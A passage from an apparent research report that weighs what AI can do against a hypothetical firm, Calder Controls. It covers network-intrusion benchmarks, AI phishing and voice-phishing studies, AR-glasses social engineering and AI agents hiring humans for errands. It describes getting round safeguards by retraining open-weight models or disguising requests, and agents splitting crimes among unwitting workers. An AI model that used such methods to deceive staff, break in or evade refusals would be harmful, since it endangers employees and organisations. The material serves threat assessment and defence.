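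Haigh thinks defenders could detect such attacks, according to Diario TI, but detection helps only if they react in time. NCSC therefore advises organisations to monitor their systems continuously, prepare to isolate and recover compromised machines, and fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. It also recommends protecting administrators' accounts, which would have slowed CISA's red team considerably. Much of the remaining advice is about preventing entry, for example by removing unnecessary connections to the internet. Haigh thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and acknowledges that none of the protective measures are new but says they have become urgent.

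### Results across several scenarios

A second set of tests makes it less likely that Zero Energy was a fluke. Irregular's CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, including planning, adapting to what it finds and recovering from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra was much better than the older model at long attacks in both tests, but the size of the improvement differed. The success rate rose from zero to 100% on Zero Energy and roughly doubled on CyScenarioBench. On a single network, one obstacle that only the newer model can overcome can make the older model fail every time, while the newer one may always succeed. An average over several scenarios hides such jumps, and it is probably a better guide to how a model would do on a network it hasn't been tested on.

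By that measure, GPT-6 Astra still fails about four times in ten. It does better on Irregular's short, well-defined challenges, solving 20 of the 22 at least once. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a short challenge counts as solved if any one attempt succeeds. Even so, they fit the pattern on AISI's ranges, where models mastered the separate skills before they could reliably combine them.

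### Open-weight models

Safeguards and company approval protect Calder only while the best models stay on their developers' servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it so that it no longer refuses. These barriers therefore help only until open-weight models catch up with the best ones.

Open-weight models' lag behind the best models has been shrinking. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, it was 6 to 10 months. Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, gives a more recent figure of 4 to 6 months and attributes it to AISI. On this basis, Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' attacking ability during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 6 months, an equivalent open-weight model would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

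That date is uncertain, and it could easily be too early for the work that follows a break-in. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on self-contained tasks. AISI also warns that the lag it measured can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra models have since become much more capable than both.

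There is also reason to expect open-weight models to catch up eventually. AISI believes the ability to attack networks is a by-product of better programming and greater independence. If so, developers who want those qualities for ordinary work will tend to produce attacking ability too, even unintentionally.

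## Which kinds of social engineering can AI carry out from a distance?

An intruder who can't find a usable software flaw can try to get a password from an employee instead. At Calder Controls the testers try this twice, with an email to one employee and a telephone call to the help desk. For each attempt, they choose a person, invent a pretext (a false reason for making contact), hold a conversation if the pretext requires one, and use whatever they gain. A phishing email often needs no conversation, because the recipient only has to click. A telephone caller has to answer questions immediately, and a video caller also needs a convincing face.

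AI can write emails and hold phone conversations that deceive a substantial share of people. There is much less evidence about what AI can do after someone clicks a link or gives away a secret, because researchers usually stop at that point for ethical reasons.

### Personalised email at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. It compared emails written by people with those written by AI, and generic messages with personalised ones.

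The automated system started with only an email address, searched the web for it, and read the first five results. Language models then wrote a profile of the person, picked a suitable sender from a list that the researchers had prepared, and wrote the email. This worked only for the 4,010 employees who had left some public trace online. For comparison, a senior phishing researcher wrote to 100 of those employees, chosen at random. The researcher used the same senders and kind of information, and spent seven minutes on each person.

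| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by the expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0%, calculated from emails sent rather than emails delivered. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, says personalised AI emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones. The paper says personalisation almost tripled the click rate.

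Both figures overstate the effect of personalisation because they compare different groups of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had a public trace, while most recipients of generic emails had none. Of the 547 employees with public traces who received generic emails, 32 (5.9%) clicked. Personalised AI emails drew clicks about 1.8 times as often. That is still a clear improvement, and the personalised emails cost only about $0.03 each, or roughly $0.30 per click.

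The expert did much better than the AI. Only 99 of the expert's emails were delivered, so the expert's true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. However, all 99 came from one specialist, and a typical criminal might do worse.

If Calder's testers have to deceive one particular employee, they should have the expert write the email. If anyone at the company will do, AI is more practical. If half of Calder's 400 employees have information about them online, AI-written personalised emails to those 200 would cost about $6 and, at the German rate, produce about 21 clicks. The expert would need more than 23 hours to write that many.

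More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of its emails, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. Czybik and colleagues found that models given long profiles paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which may have made the emails less convincing. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, although they were not clearly less likely to click on generic emails.

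### Why a smaller study put AI level with experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, reached a different result with 101 volunteers. Ordinary scam emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, while emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each drew clicks from 54%. When a person checked and adjusted the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

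The samples help explain why all these rates are so much higher than the German ones. Heiding and colleagues recruited people around universities, offered them a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Having signed up for such emails, they had a reason to open them. The German employees worked at a university that ran regular phishing training and, a week before the first emails, warned them that a phishing exercise was coming.

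But the difference in samples can't easily explain why AI matched the experts in one study and fell far behind them in the other. In both studies, experts' personalised emails did four to five times as well as generic emails written by people, if the German comparison is limited to employees with public traces. Only the AI emails did relatively worse in Germany.

The difference in models is the most likely reason. Heiding and colleagues mainly used two of the best models of 2024, GPT-4o to research people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write to them. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics processor, because the university required privacy and they wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these small models.

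The AI in the smaller study also had better information. Participants in that study stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made it easy to find the right person online, and 88% of the resulting profiles were accurate. The German system had only an email address. Poor information can't fully explain its weaker results, though, because the German expert worked from similar web pages and still got more than twice the AI's click rate.

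Chance may also have affected the results. If the 101 volunteers were split about evenly, each group had about 25 people, and the true rate behind a measured 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The study shows that personalised AI emails can work much better than ordinary scams, but it is weak evidence that AI and experts are equally good.

Figures from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, also suggest that the model matters. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*, Hoxhunt's AI emails were 31% less effective than those of its human testers in 2023 and 10% less effective in 2024. By March 2025 they were 24% more effective. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the threat, but its early result resembles one from IBM, which in 2023 found click rates of 14% for a human-written email and 11% for an AI-written one. All these experiments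 used models that are far out of date, so the German rate is probably well below what a current model would achieve.

Some studies collect opinions instead of counting clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated AI-written spear phishing as less suspicious than real examples. That fits the other results, but people rating emails for a survey read them more carefully than they would during a working day, and they have no link to click.

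Email filters may not stop these messages. Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filters, which flagged one. Language models may be better at detecting such emails. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine 381 emails, and it classified 97% of them correctly without flagging any legitimate ones. The two tests used different emails, so they don't show that Claude would have caught Czybik and colleagues' German ones.

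### What people say they would do after hearing a recording

Voice phishing used to need a human caller for each conversation, which limited how many people a criminal could reach. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI removes that limit. They surveyed 4,100 US adults, who each heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call. Six AI voice systems produced some of the calls, and human speakers recorded others for comparison.

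Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or weren't sure. The rate varied a lot with the story. It was lowest for requests that appeared to come from a bank card company or an email provider, and reached 36% for a cloned voice posing as a relative in distress. The best AI voices scored about as well as the human ones. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted participants' answers better than whether they thought the caller was human.

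The 16.5% counts people who were unsure, so it doesn't estimate how many would fall for a real call, where an unsure person might ask a colleague or hang up. The participants also knew that they were answering a survey and had no money or password at stake. But a real caller can apply pressure, and many people find it hard to refuse someone who is waiting for an answer. The survey can't show which effect is larger.

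A recording also can't answer a question, react to doubt or change its story, which is the hardest part of the caller's work. The survey therefore measured how convincing a prepared call sounds, not whether AI can hold a conversation with someone who resists.

The survey's cost estimates have the same weakness because they rest partly on what people said they would do. Heiding and colleagues calculated that a criminal who paid human callers US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour. A somewhat lower success rate would turn that profit into a loss. But voice systems are getting cheaper, and a criminal can run many calls at once.

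### Live calls to a secretary

In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested live conversations using ViKing, an automated caller they built from commercial services. One service transcribed the other person's speech, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, and another service read it aloud.

For ethical reasons, the study tested ViKing on 240 paid volunteers rather than real victims. Each volunteer played the secretary of an invented company, with a page of invented company data, and took three calls without being told that the callers were AI. Two calls were harmless. In the third, ViKing posed as a business partner or a colleague and tried to obtain the chief executive's private number or the secretary's password or social security number.

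ViKing succeeded with 124 of the 240 volunteers, or 52%. The rate depended heavily on how clearly the researchers had warned the volunteers beforehand.

| Instructions to the volunteers | Gave the secret away | Gave the password away, when ViKing asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 77% | 70% |
| Also, don't give confidential information to strangers | 58% | 40% |
| Also, examples of what counts as confidential | 38% | 35% |
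| Also, a video about recent telephone attacks on the company | 33% | 30% |

Each figure in the last column comes from only 20 people, so the small differences between the lower rows mean little. The overall trend is much more certain. Clear instructions more than halved ViKing's success rate, but a third of the best-prepared volunteers still gave the information away.

These results are better evidence than the survey's because the volunteers disclosed something in a conversation where they could have refused. But the results don't apply directly to Calder. A volunteer loses nothing by revealing an invented password and may think the researchers want them to play a helpful secretary. An employee at a real help desk could lose their job, and may have a system that requires proof of the caller's identity.

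The failed calls show that putting the caller off is a simple defence. Of the 116 volunteers who didn't disclose the secret, 48 neither agreed nor refused, but said they weren't authorised, offered to pass the call to a colleague, or asked for an email. ViKing then hung up. A rule that the help desk must always call back on a known number would put off every caller in the same way. However, a more persistent agent might have got further. Figueiredo and colleagues had told ViKing not to insist too much because earlier versions had made calls long and expensive.

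After the researchers revealed that the caller was an AI, 56% of the volunteers said they had suspected this from the start, and fewer than 4% said they had never suspected it. Some of this is probably hindsight, but the answers still suggest that a caller can get a password without passing for human, which agrees with the survey's finding about persuasiveness. The ability to recognize an AI voice may therefore protect employees less than one would expect. Experiments such as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) measure this ability by playing people voice samples and asking whether each is human.

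ViKing did only part of the attack. The researchers gave it a person to call, a goal and a character to play, and ViKing held the conversation. That part cost $0.50 to $1.16 per success, using a model that developers have since replaced several times.

### AI callers at DEF CON

AI callers have phoned real companies in contests at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. In 2024 the organisers set an AI system against two experienced human callers, JC and Snow. IT Brew's *DEF CON's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024) reports that the pair had not competed there for almost 11 years. Snow is Stephanie Carruthers of IBM, who a year earlier had blamed AI's weaker phishing results on its poor grasp of emotions.

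Both sides had 22 minutes to get employees to reveal pieces of information worth different numbers of points. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, reports that the AI obtained 17 pieces and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450. Their pieces were worth 125 points on average, compared with 85 for the AI's. Carpenter, who helped build the AI system and works for a company that sells security training, attributes the human win to a better pretext, which let the pair ask for valuable information near the start of a call.

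Carpenter argues that a person could write a better pretext into the AI's instructions. That is plausible, but then the person would have invented the pretext. The contest is good evidence that an AI caller can keep real employees talking, but much weaker evidence about which side is better, because one more cooperative employee could have changed the result.

A later DEF CON contest, the Battle of the Bots, had only AI callers. Five teams built agents that telephoned employees at companies the organisers had assigned, and no team member could speak during a call. The winning team says in DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice* that its agent persuaded one employee to visit a web address and read back an error code from the page. The employee did something on a computer at the caller's request, which goes further than disclosing a fact. But the team could listen in and switch between three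 agents with different personalities, so people may have made some decisions about how to handle a call.

Professional testers have begun to use such agents outside contests. *Vishing At Scale*, a talk at the Dutch security conference ONE Conference, was given by a tester who had personally made more than a thousand calls and now uses fully automated voice agents against large companies and government bodies. According to the speaker, the agents can make many calls in parallel and send a text message or email mid-call. The talk's abstract gives no success rates and says the work wasn't a controlled study, but it indicates that at least one professional finds the agents good enough for paid work.

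### Live video

There is less evidence about video. The best-known case became public in February 2024, when Hong Kong police said that fraudsters had deceived a finance employee in a video meeting with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million). The British engineering company Arup later confirmed that it was the victim.

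The case shows that fake video can help people steal a very large sum, but not that AI can hold a conversation on video. A police officer said the fraudsters had probably prepared the footage in advance from public recordings and added artificial voices. People also chose the company, invented the story and collected the money.

Software can also change a human attacker's face and voice during a video call, while the attacker decides what to say. An AI that ran the whole call would have to produce the face, the voice and the answers together, without a noticeable delay. None of the experiments described above tested this, so the results for telephone calls can't be assumed to apply to video.

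An attacker can also use impersonation to get an account without stealing a password. According to AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, criminals have reportedly used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. If Calder hired such a person, it would give them a laptop and a login.

### How much help do models give a fraudster?

AISI has measured how much models help with planning and preparing a fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, CEO impersonation, and identity theft. It divided each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information, creating false identities, engaging the victim, avoiding detection, and reaching more victims.

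At each stage, the researchers sent the model two fixed requests. One version of the requests stated the criminal purpose openly, and another disguised it as something legitimate, such as research. A second model then graded the 20,088 answers from 1 to 6, using criteria the researchers had developed with law enforcement experts. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, and ready-to-use material 4.

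The answer scored 1 or 2 in 88.5% of cases and 4 or more in only 5.6%. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave criminals little practical help. This seems to conflict with the phishing experiments, in which even small models wrote emails that worked.

The difference arises mainly because the framework's scores depend on whether a model complies as well as on how capable it is, so a very capable model that refuses gets the lowest possible score. When requests were disguised, a small Llama model retrained to stop refusing scored highest for usable material, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, scored lowest. Among the retrained models, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more. The results therefore reflect safeguards more than the limits of AI, and a criminal can avoid those safeguards by downloading a retrained model.

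The test also sent the same requests whatever the model answered, whereas a real fraudster would rephrase a question that had failed. Disguising the purpose raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points, which suggests that rephrasing could help. The test covered only text, although Mai and colleagues note that much reported AI fraud involves artificial images and video. It used models from 2025 or earlier, without tools for sending emails or making calls, and did not measure whether the material would have deceived anyone.

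### From a click to a completed attack

A click on a link is rarely enough to get an attacker into a company. The employee usually has to type a password into a fake page, and the attacker has to get past any second login check and use the account before somebody blocks it. If the goal is money, a payment also has to go through. The email experiments did not test these later steps, because their links led only to an explanation or a survey.

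Suppose Calder's testers send 200 personalised emails and 10% of the recipients click. If 50% of those who click also enter their password, and the testers get past the second check for 20% of the passwords, each email has a 1% chance of giving them a working account. The chance of getting at least one account from 200 emails is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 50% and 20% are invented for illustration, but the calculation shows why a cheap mass attack may still succeed even if many attempts fail at every step.

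It also assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently, which overstates the attacker's chances. If one employee reports the email, Calder can delete the other 199 and block the false page. A single email to one carefully chosen person gives the company fewer chances to notice the attack and may never be discovered.

A spoken promise is weaker evidence than a click, because people can make a promise without acting on it. A disclosed password is stronger evidence than either because the attacker can use it, although it may be useless if it is out of date or the account requires a second login check. The experiments also differ in which of the four tasks AI performed.

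| Experiment | Choosing the person | Inventing the pretext | Holding the conversation | Using what was gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German emails (Czybik and colleagues) | Researchers, from staff lists | AI, with senders prepared by people | Not needed | Not tested |
| Emails to volunteers (Heiding and colleagues) | Researchers, from sign-ups | AI, with instructions by experts | Not needed | Not tested |
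| Calls to a secretary (Figueiredo and colleagues) | Researchers | Researchers | AI | Not tested |
| Battle of the Bots (DirectDefense) | Organisers assigned companies | Team members | AI, under supervision | Not tested |

AI could probably choose whom to deceive without serious difficulty, because agents can already research people online, but nobody in these experiments asked AI to decide which employee was worth targeting. For the phone calls, people also wrote the pretexts, and the pretext decided the result of the 2024 contest.

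The last column matters most for an attack on a company. CISA's human testers used phishing only to get into the network, and the Zero Energy tests showed that AI can do much of the work that follows, at least without active defenders. But those tests started inside the network, and the phishing experiments ended before anyone logged in. Researchers have so far tested these stages separately, not in a single run where an agent deceives an employee, signs in with the stolen password and continues through the network.

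## What do physical entry and face-to-face deception still require of people?

The seventh of the ten tasks for Calder's testers is to get into the office without a pass, and the eighth is to leave a device there that connects them to the internal network. Petronella Technology Group's *Physical Penetration Testing* explains how such findings build on each other. A tester uses a copied badge to reach a network closet, gains a foothold there, and then uses the network test to find out how far that access extends.

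AI can prepare much of such a visit, but a person still has to go. An AI could try to get around this by advising the person who goes, hiring someone to go, or sending a machine.

### What a tester does on site

In Sophos' *Physical Security Testing* (2025), customers can choose an escorted or a covert test. The tester looks for and exploits flaws in one building's perimeter, and tries to reach places such as server closets or sensitive office areas. According to ISACA's *Physical Penetration Testing*, a test may also include impersonating an employee or stealing company property.

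The work starts with research, some of which the tester has to do in person. In Rapid7's *This One Time on a Pen Test Part 5* (2018), a tester describes searching online and then watching from the client's car park as employees arrived. The tester noted how they dressed, what their badges looked like and where they went in.

| Part of the visit | What needs knowledge | What needs a body |
|---|---|---|
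| Observing the site | Address, opening hours, who visits and why | Seeing what no published picture shows |
| Getting through the door | A believable reason to be there | Arriving, facing the receptionist, opening the door |
| Behaving plausibly inside | Names, company vocabulary, the layout | Walking around, answering questions, reading faces |
| Leaving evidence of access | What the customer will accept as proof | Taking the photograph or placing the agreed marker |

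A model can supply much of the middle column, although its plan for a visit may rest on outdated facts. The last column is harder, partly because somebody has to pull the handle and carry the device. Improvisation matters at least as much. If a tester tells Calder's receptionist that she is there to see the head of engineering, and the head of engineering then walks past, the tester has a second or two to react, and her face and posture are part of the reaction.

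Presence also makes people trust a visitor. Someone already inside and dressed like everyone else looks like a colleague. An employee who would refuse to read out a password over the phone may still hold a door for that person.

Finally, whoever enters the building can get caught. Petronella's testers carry a letter of authorisation and agree on stop conditions and safe words beforehand. A burglar has no such letter and risks arrest at every attempt, so physical attacks don't scale the way phishing does. One failed visit may put the intruder in custody, where the police can ask who else was involved. An AI can't take over this risk, so it has to find somebody willing to accept it.

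Authorised testers are also responsible for how they treat employees. *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* warns that deceiving employees in person can upset them, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. A tester in the room can see that an employee is distressed and stop the test.

### Advice through glasses

The first way around the limit is for a person to be physically present while a model does some of the thinking. Two Chinese-led studies by overlapping teams tested this with augmented reality glasses, which have a camera and microphone and can show or speak text to the wearer. A model identifies the person the wearer is talking to, profiles them from their public posts, and suggests what to say next.

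*On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called SEAR on 60 people, who took turns playing attacker and target in simulated coffee shops and networking events. Each had one conversation without help, one with AR glasses and a general model, and one with the full system. After the conversation with the full system, 93.3% said they would definitely or probably open a photo link from the other person, and 85% said they would take a phone call.

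These figures are weak evidence that the glasses help an attacker. They are based on what people said they would do, in a study whose questionnaire referred to the system by name. Bi and colleagues give no matching figures for the unaided conversations, and people who have just had a pleasant chat might open a photo link anyway. The reported rise in trust also lacks a matching comparison. Before the conversation, 26.7% of participants gave the highest trust score, and afterwards 76.7% gave one of the two highest. Another 35% were sceptical at first, so the share giving one of the two highest scores beforehand could have been anywhere from 27% to 65%.

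SEAR was also slow, taking 43.3 seconds on average to produce a profile. In *PhySE*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 10.5 seconds by training the model on pictures and social information in advance, so it had less to look up during the conversation. Their system also chooses between building rapport, appearing credible and making a request, depending on how the target responds. They tested it on 60 people in 360 conversations.

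| Help for the attacker | Average rating of the conversation (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.03 |
| Glasses and a general model | 4.13 |
| SEAR | 4.73 |
| PhySE | 4.83 |
| PhySE without its specially trained vision model | 2.93 |
| PhySE without its choice of strategy | 3.00 |

The difference between SEAR and PhySE is small enough to be due to chance. In the last two rows, attackers with half the system did slightly worse than those with no help and much worse than those with a general model. Yu, Yang and colleagues take these rows as proof that both parts of the system matter, but that doesn't explain why having half of it would be worse than having none, or so much worse than using a general model. The ratings may depend partly on how participants compared the versions.

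Speed is still a problem at a reception desk. The wearer needs a profile only once per person but a suggestion at every turn, and the average delay for suggestions rose from 2.8 seconds with SEAR to 5.8 with PhySE. Most people would notice a visitor who waited six seconds before answering a simple question. Both systems used small models on a single graphics card, so newer ones could probably respond faster, but the glasses would still supply only words. Nobody in either study had to get past a guard, and both teams treated the conversation as preparation for a later message or call.

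Ordinary smart glasses do less. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that current products can help when the wearer asks, but remembering reliably over time and acting on the wearer's behalf require more advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Meta plans to add its Muse agent to its glasses for tasks such as booking appointments.

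Face recognition would be more useful to an intruder, who could greet Calder's staff by name. Meta has developed code for this, called NameTag. PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the design compares faces captured by the glasses' camera with a database on the user's phone. Meta had not released it by mid-September 2026, and PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026) reports that the company removed it from the glasses' companion app after protests. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for Meta, because SEAR and PhySE both ran on glasses that anyone could buy, connected to a separate computer.

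In all these cases the AI is an adviser, the lowest of the three degrees of involvement. The person wearing the glasses still walks in, does the talking and takes the risk.

### Hiring someone to go

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people. An agent can search for workers, post a task, look at the proof a worker sends back, and release the payment. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, a report from the site's first weeks, also describes listings for setting up hardware in offices or data closets, which is close to the eighth task at Calder.

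Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026. Posters had submitted 99 of them (33%) through a software interface instead of the web page. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, because a person can use the same interface. But some posters were clearly running software. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another poster told workers to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's computer could use. The share of automated posts may be higher than 33%, since a program can also operate the web page.

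The two researchers labelled the tasks independently and found six classes of abuse.

| Class | Tasks | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
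| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |

The paper's headline price of $25 per worker is the median for all tasks on the site except two joke listings, and most of the abusive tasks were cheaper. The number of abusive tasks is uncertain. The six classes add up to 35 tasks, or 12% of the total, but when Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, they counted 51 abusive tasks among the 52 that the rules flagged. They wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 tasks, so the near-perfect result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on new ones.

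Few of these tasks required anyone to visit a site. Mehta and Deshkumar count 14 on-site tasks, though the percentage they give (8.3%) would mean about 25. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance tasks were phone calls. The task closest to face-to-face deception required workers to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person. None of the six classes involved entering a building without permission.

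For Calder, the interview tasks may be the more serious threat, because someone hired for a remote job under a false profile gets a login without passing the reception desk.

Most of the posted work also never happened. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 workers. The paper reports that 0.8% of these were filled, although another of its counts implies 2.4%. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. Agents accounted for a third of posts overall, but about a quarter after the launch week.

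A journalist's experience fits these numbers. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts two days that WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent on the site. At first no agent contacted him, though he asked for only $5 an hour. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. For a third job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each, he took a taxi to the pickup point, but the contact changed the location during the ride and the flyers weren't ready. Rogers earned nothing, and every job was advertising for AI start-ups.

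This is one person's account of a new website, but it shows how much ordinary management an agent needs to get right. Sending a worker to the wrong place for flyers wastes a taxi fare, but the whole attack may end if a worker arrives at Calder at the wrong time with the wrong story.

More people have since signed up to the site. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported the platform's figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and RentAHuman's own page advertises over 787,000 profiles. Neither number measures completed jobs. A few weeks after the launch, Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that the typical job was holding up a sign in public, and compared the site to a platform for marketing stunts. Agents have improved a great deal since February and can also use older sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, so those early months are not good evidence of a lasting limit.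 But there is little evidence so far that agents can reliably get even harmless errands done this way.

### When the worker doesn't know

An AI agent might not need to find a willing criminal. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that divide a crime into small jobs, each of which looks harmless to the person who does it. English law calls such a person an innocent agent. Krook retells an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder because his wife didn't know about the poison.

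A criminal who deliberately uses an AI in the husband's place is clearly liable, because the criminal planned the offence. Krook is more concerned about an agent that commits a crime nobody asked for. Its user didn't intend the crime, its developer didn't foresee it, the worker may not have known, and the agent isn't a legal person. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* counts 20 combinations of actor and scenario in Krook's analysis. One leads directly to criminal liability, ten do so only if the person had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, and nine lead to none. The count doesn't show how often each combination would arise. Someone who directs an agent against Calder falls under the one that leads directly to liability.

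Dividing the work like this suits some parts of a break-in much better than others. A person can photograph Calder's entrance or collect a package from a storage unit without suspecting anything, and Help Net Security points out that neither would trigger an alert. But most workers asked to walk past reception into a server room would realise that something was wrong, and under Krook's reading, a worker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may also be liable. Someone who believed that Calder had agreed to the visit might still be innocent, but would have good reason to tell the truth when challenged.

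### Is it the AI's own ability?

If an agent paid a stranger $100 to get into Calder's server room and the stranger succeeded, Krook would count this as something the AI can do, since an agent that hires a person gains "all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to". There is a good case for this view, because an agent gets credit for scanning a network even though somebody else wrote the scanner, and an AI caller gets credit for obtaining a password even though an employee disclosed it. Calder also suffers the same loss no matter who entered the room.

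Mehta and Deshkumar similarly think security planners should now ask what an agent can pay a person to do, as well as what it can do itself.

The case against crediting an AI agent with a physical entry made by someone it hired is that the worker supplies the skills in question: improvising, reading a face and passing for a colleague. Unlike a scanner, which does the same thing for everyone, the worker can also refuse, get lost or call the police. Anyone with a credit card could hire people online long before agents could, so a successful visit may be better evidence of the worker's abilities than of the model's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the term "escalation" rather than "delegation" for such arrangements, because the agent is asking a person to do something it can't do, or to accept responsibility for a judgement it can't make.

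How much credit the AI deserves depends on who supplies the skill. Almost anyone can photograph an office from the street, so credit for a useful picture belongs mainly to whoever decided what to photograph and why. If the worker has to talk past a receptionist, the agent arranged the deception but the worker carried it out. This isn't an end-to-end attack by AI, since a person helped between the start and the goal, but Calder's guards should still prepare for it.

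To measure how much the agent contributes, researchers could send ordinary hired workers on authorised visits, some directed by an agent and others given only the goal, and compare how many got in. Neither Krook nor Mehta and Deshkumar ran such an experiment, and the studies of glasses covered only conversation.

### Robots and drones

A machine that got in by itself would settle the argument, because no hired person would be involved. A drone could already do some of the watching by photographing a roof or a fence from angles that street pictures miss, but it can't pass for a member of staff. A robot on the ground would have to manage doors, stairs and lifts in an unfamiliar building. Four-legged robots that climb stairs and open doors have been on sale for years, but they typically need a person to steer them or teach them a route.

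None of the studies discussed here sent a robot or drone into an unfamiliar building to test its security, so they give no success rate for machine intruders. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from street-view tests by Mao and colleagues, in which models often failed to find things because they navigated poorly. Those models were only moving through stored photographs, with no locked doors and nobody watching. A robot would have live pictures, though, and could go back for another look.

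Even a robot that navigated perfectly would lack a human intruder's main advantage, which is attracting little attention. People at Calder would immediately notice a strange machine in the corridor, though it might go unnoticed in a hospital or warehouse where staff walk past delivery robots every day.

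## Which attacks on hardware can AI perform?

The ninth task at Calder Controls is to extract a secret key from the chip in one of its refrigeration controllers. Calder sells the controllers, so anyone can buy one and take it apart at home without entering the company's building.

AI has achieved the most in hardware attacks that need the least physical handling. Some attacks need only a network connection to the device or a copy of its firmware. The rest need someone to wire the device to instruments, place probes on its circuit board, or open the chip.

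### Controllers on a network

In AISI's Cooling Tower range, a model reached the machines that run a plant. The simplest controllers in such a plant have only kilobytes of memory and no ordinary operating system, so an intruder can't log in and look around, and can only send messages and watch how the device responds.

*APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for these devices. It could construct messages in three industrial protocols but had no ready-made exploits. In each run it had to find the devices, attack them, set up a filter to block the attack, and check that the filter worked. The attack usually meant making a device crash or shut down.

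With one model, MiniMax M2.5, the agent completed 63 of 70 runs, or 90%. All seven failures were in one set-up, where the devices were behind two other layers of the network. The agent crashed the first device, then stalled when it had to work out how to reach the next. The paper's abstract applies the 90% figure to all 290 runs in the study, but the agent completed 258 of those, or 89%.

Five models also attempted three versions of the task, ten times each:

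| Model | Simple attack, with hints | Simple attack, no hints | Multi-step attack, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
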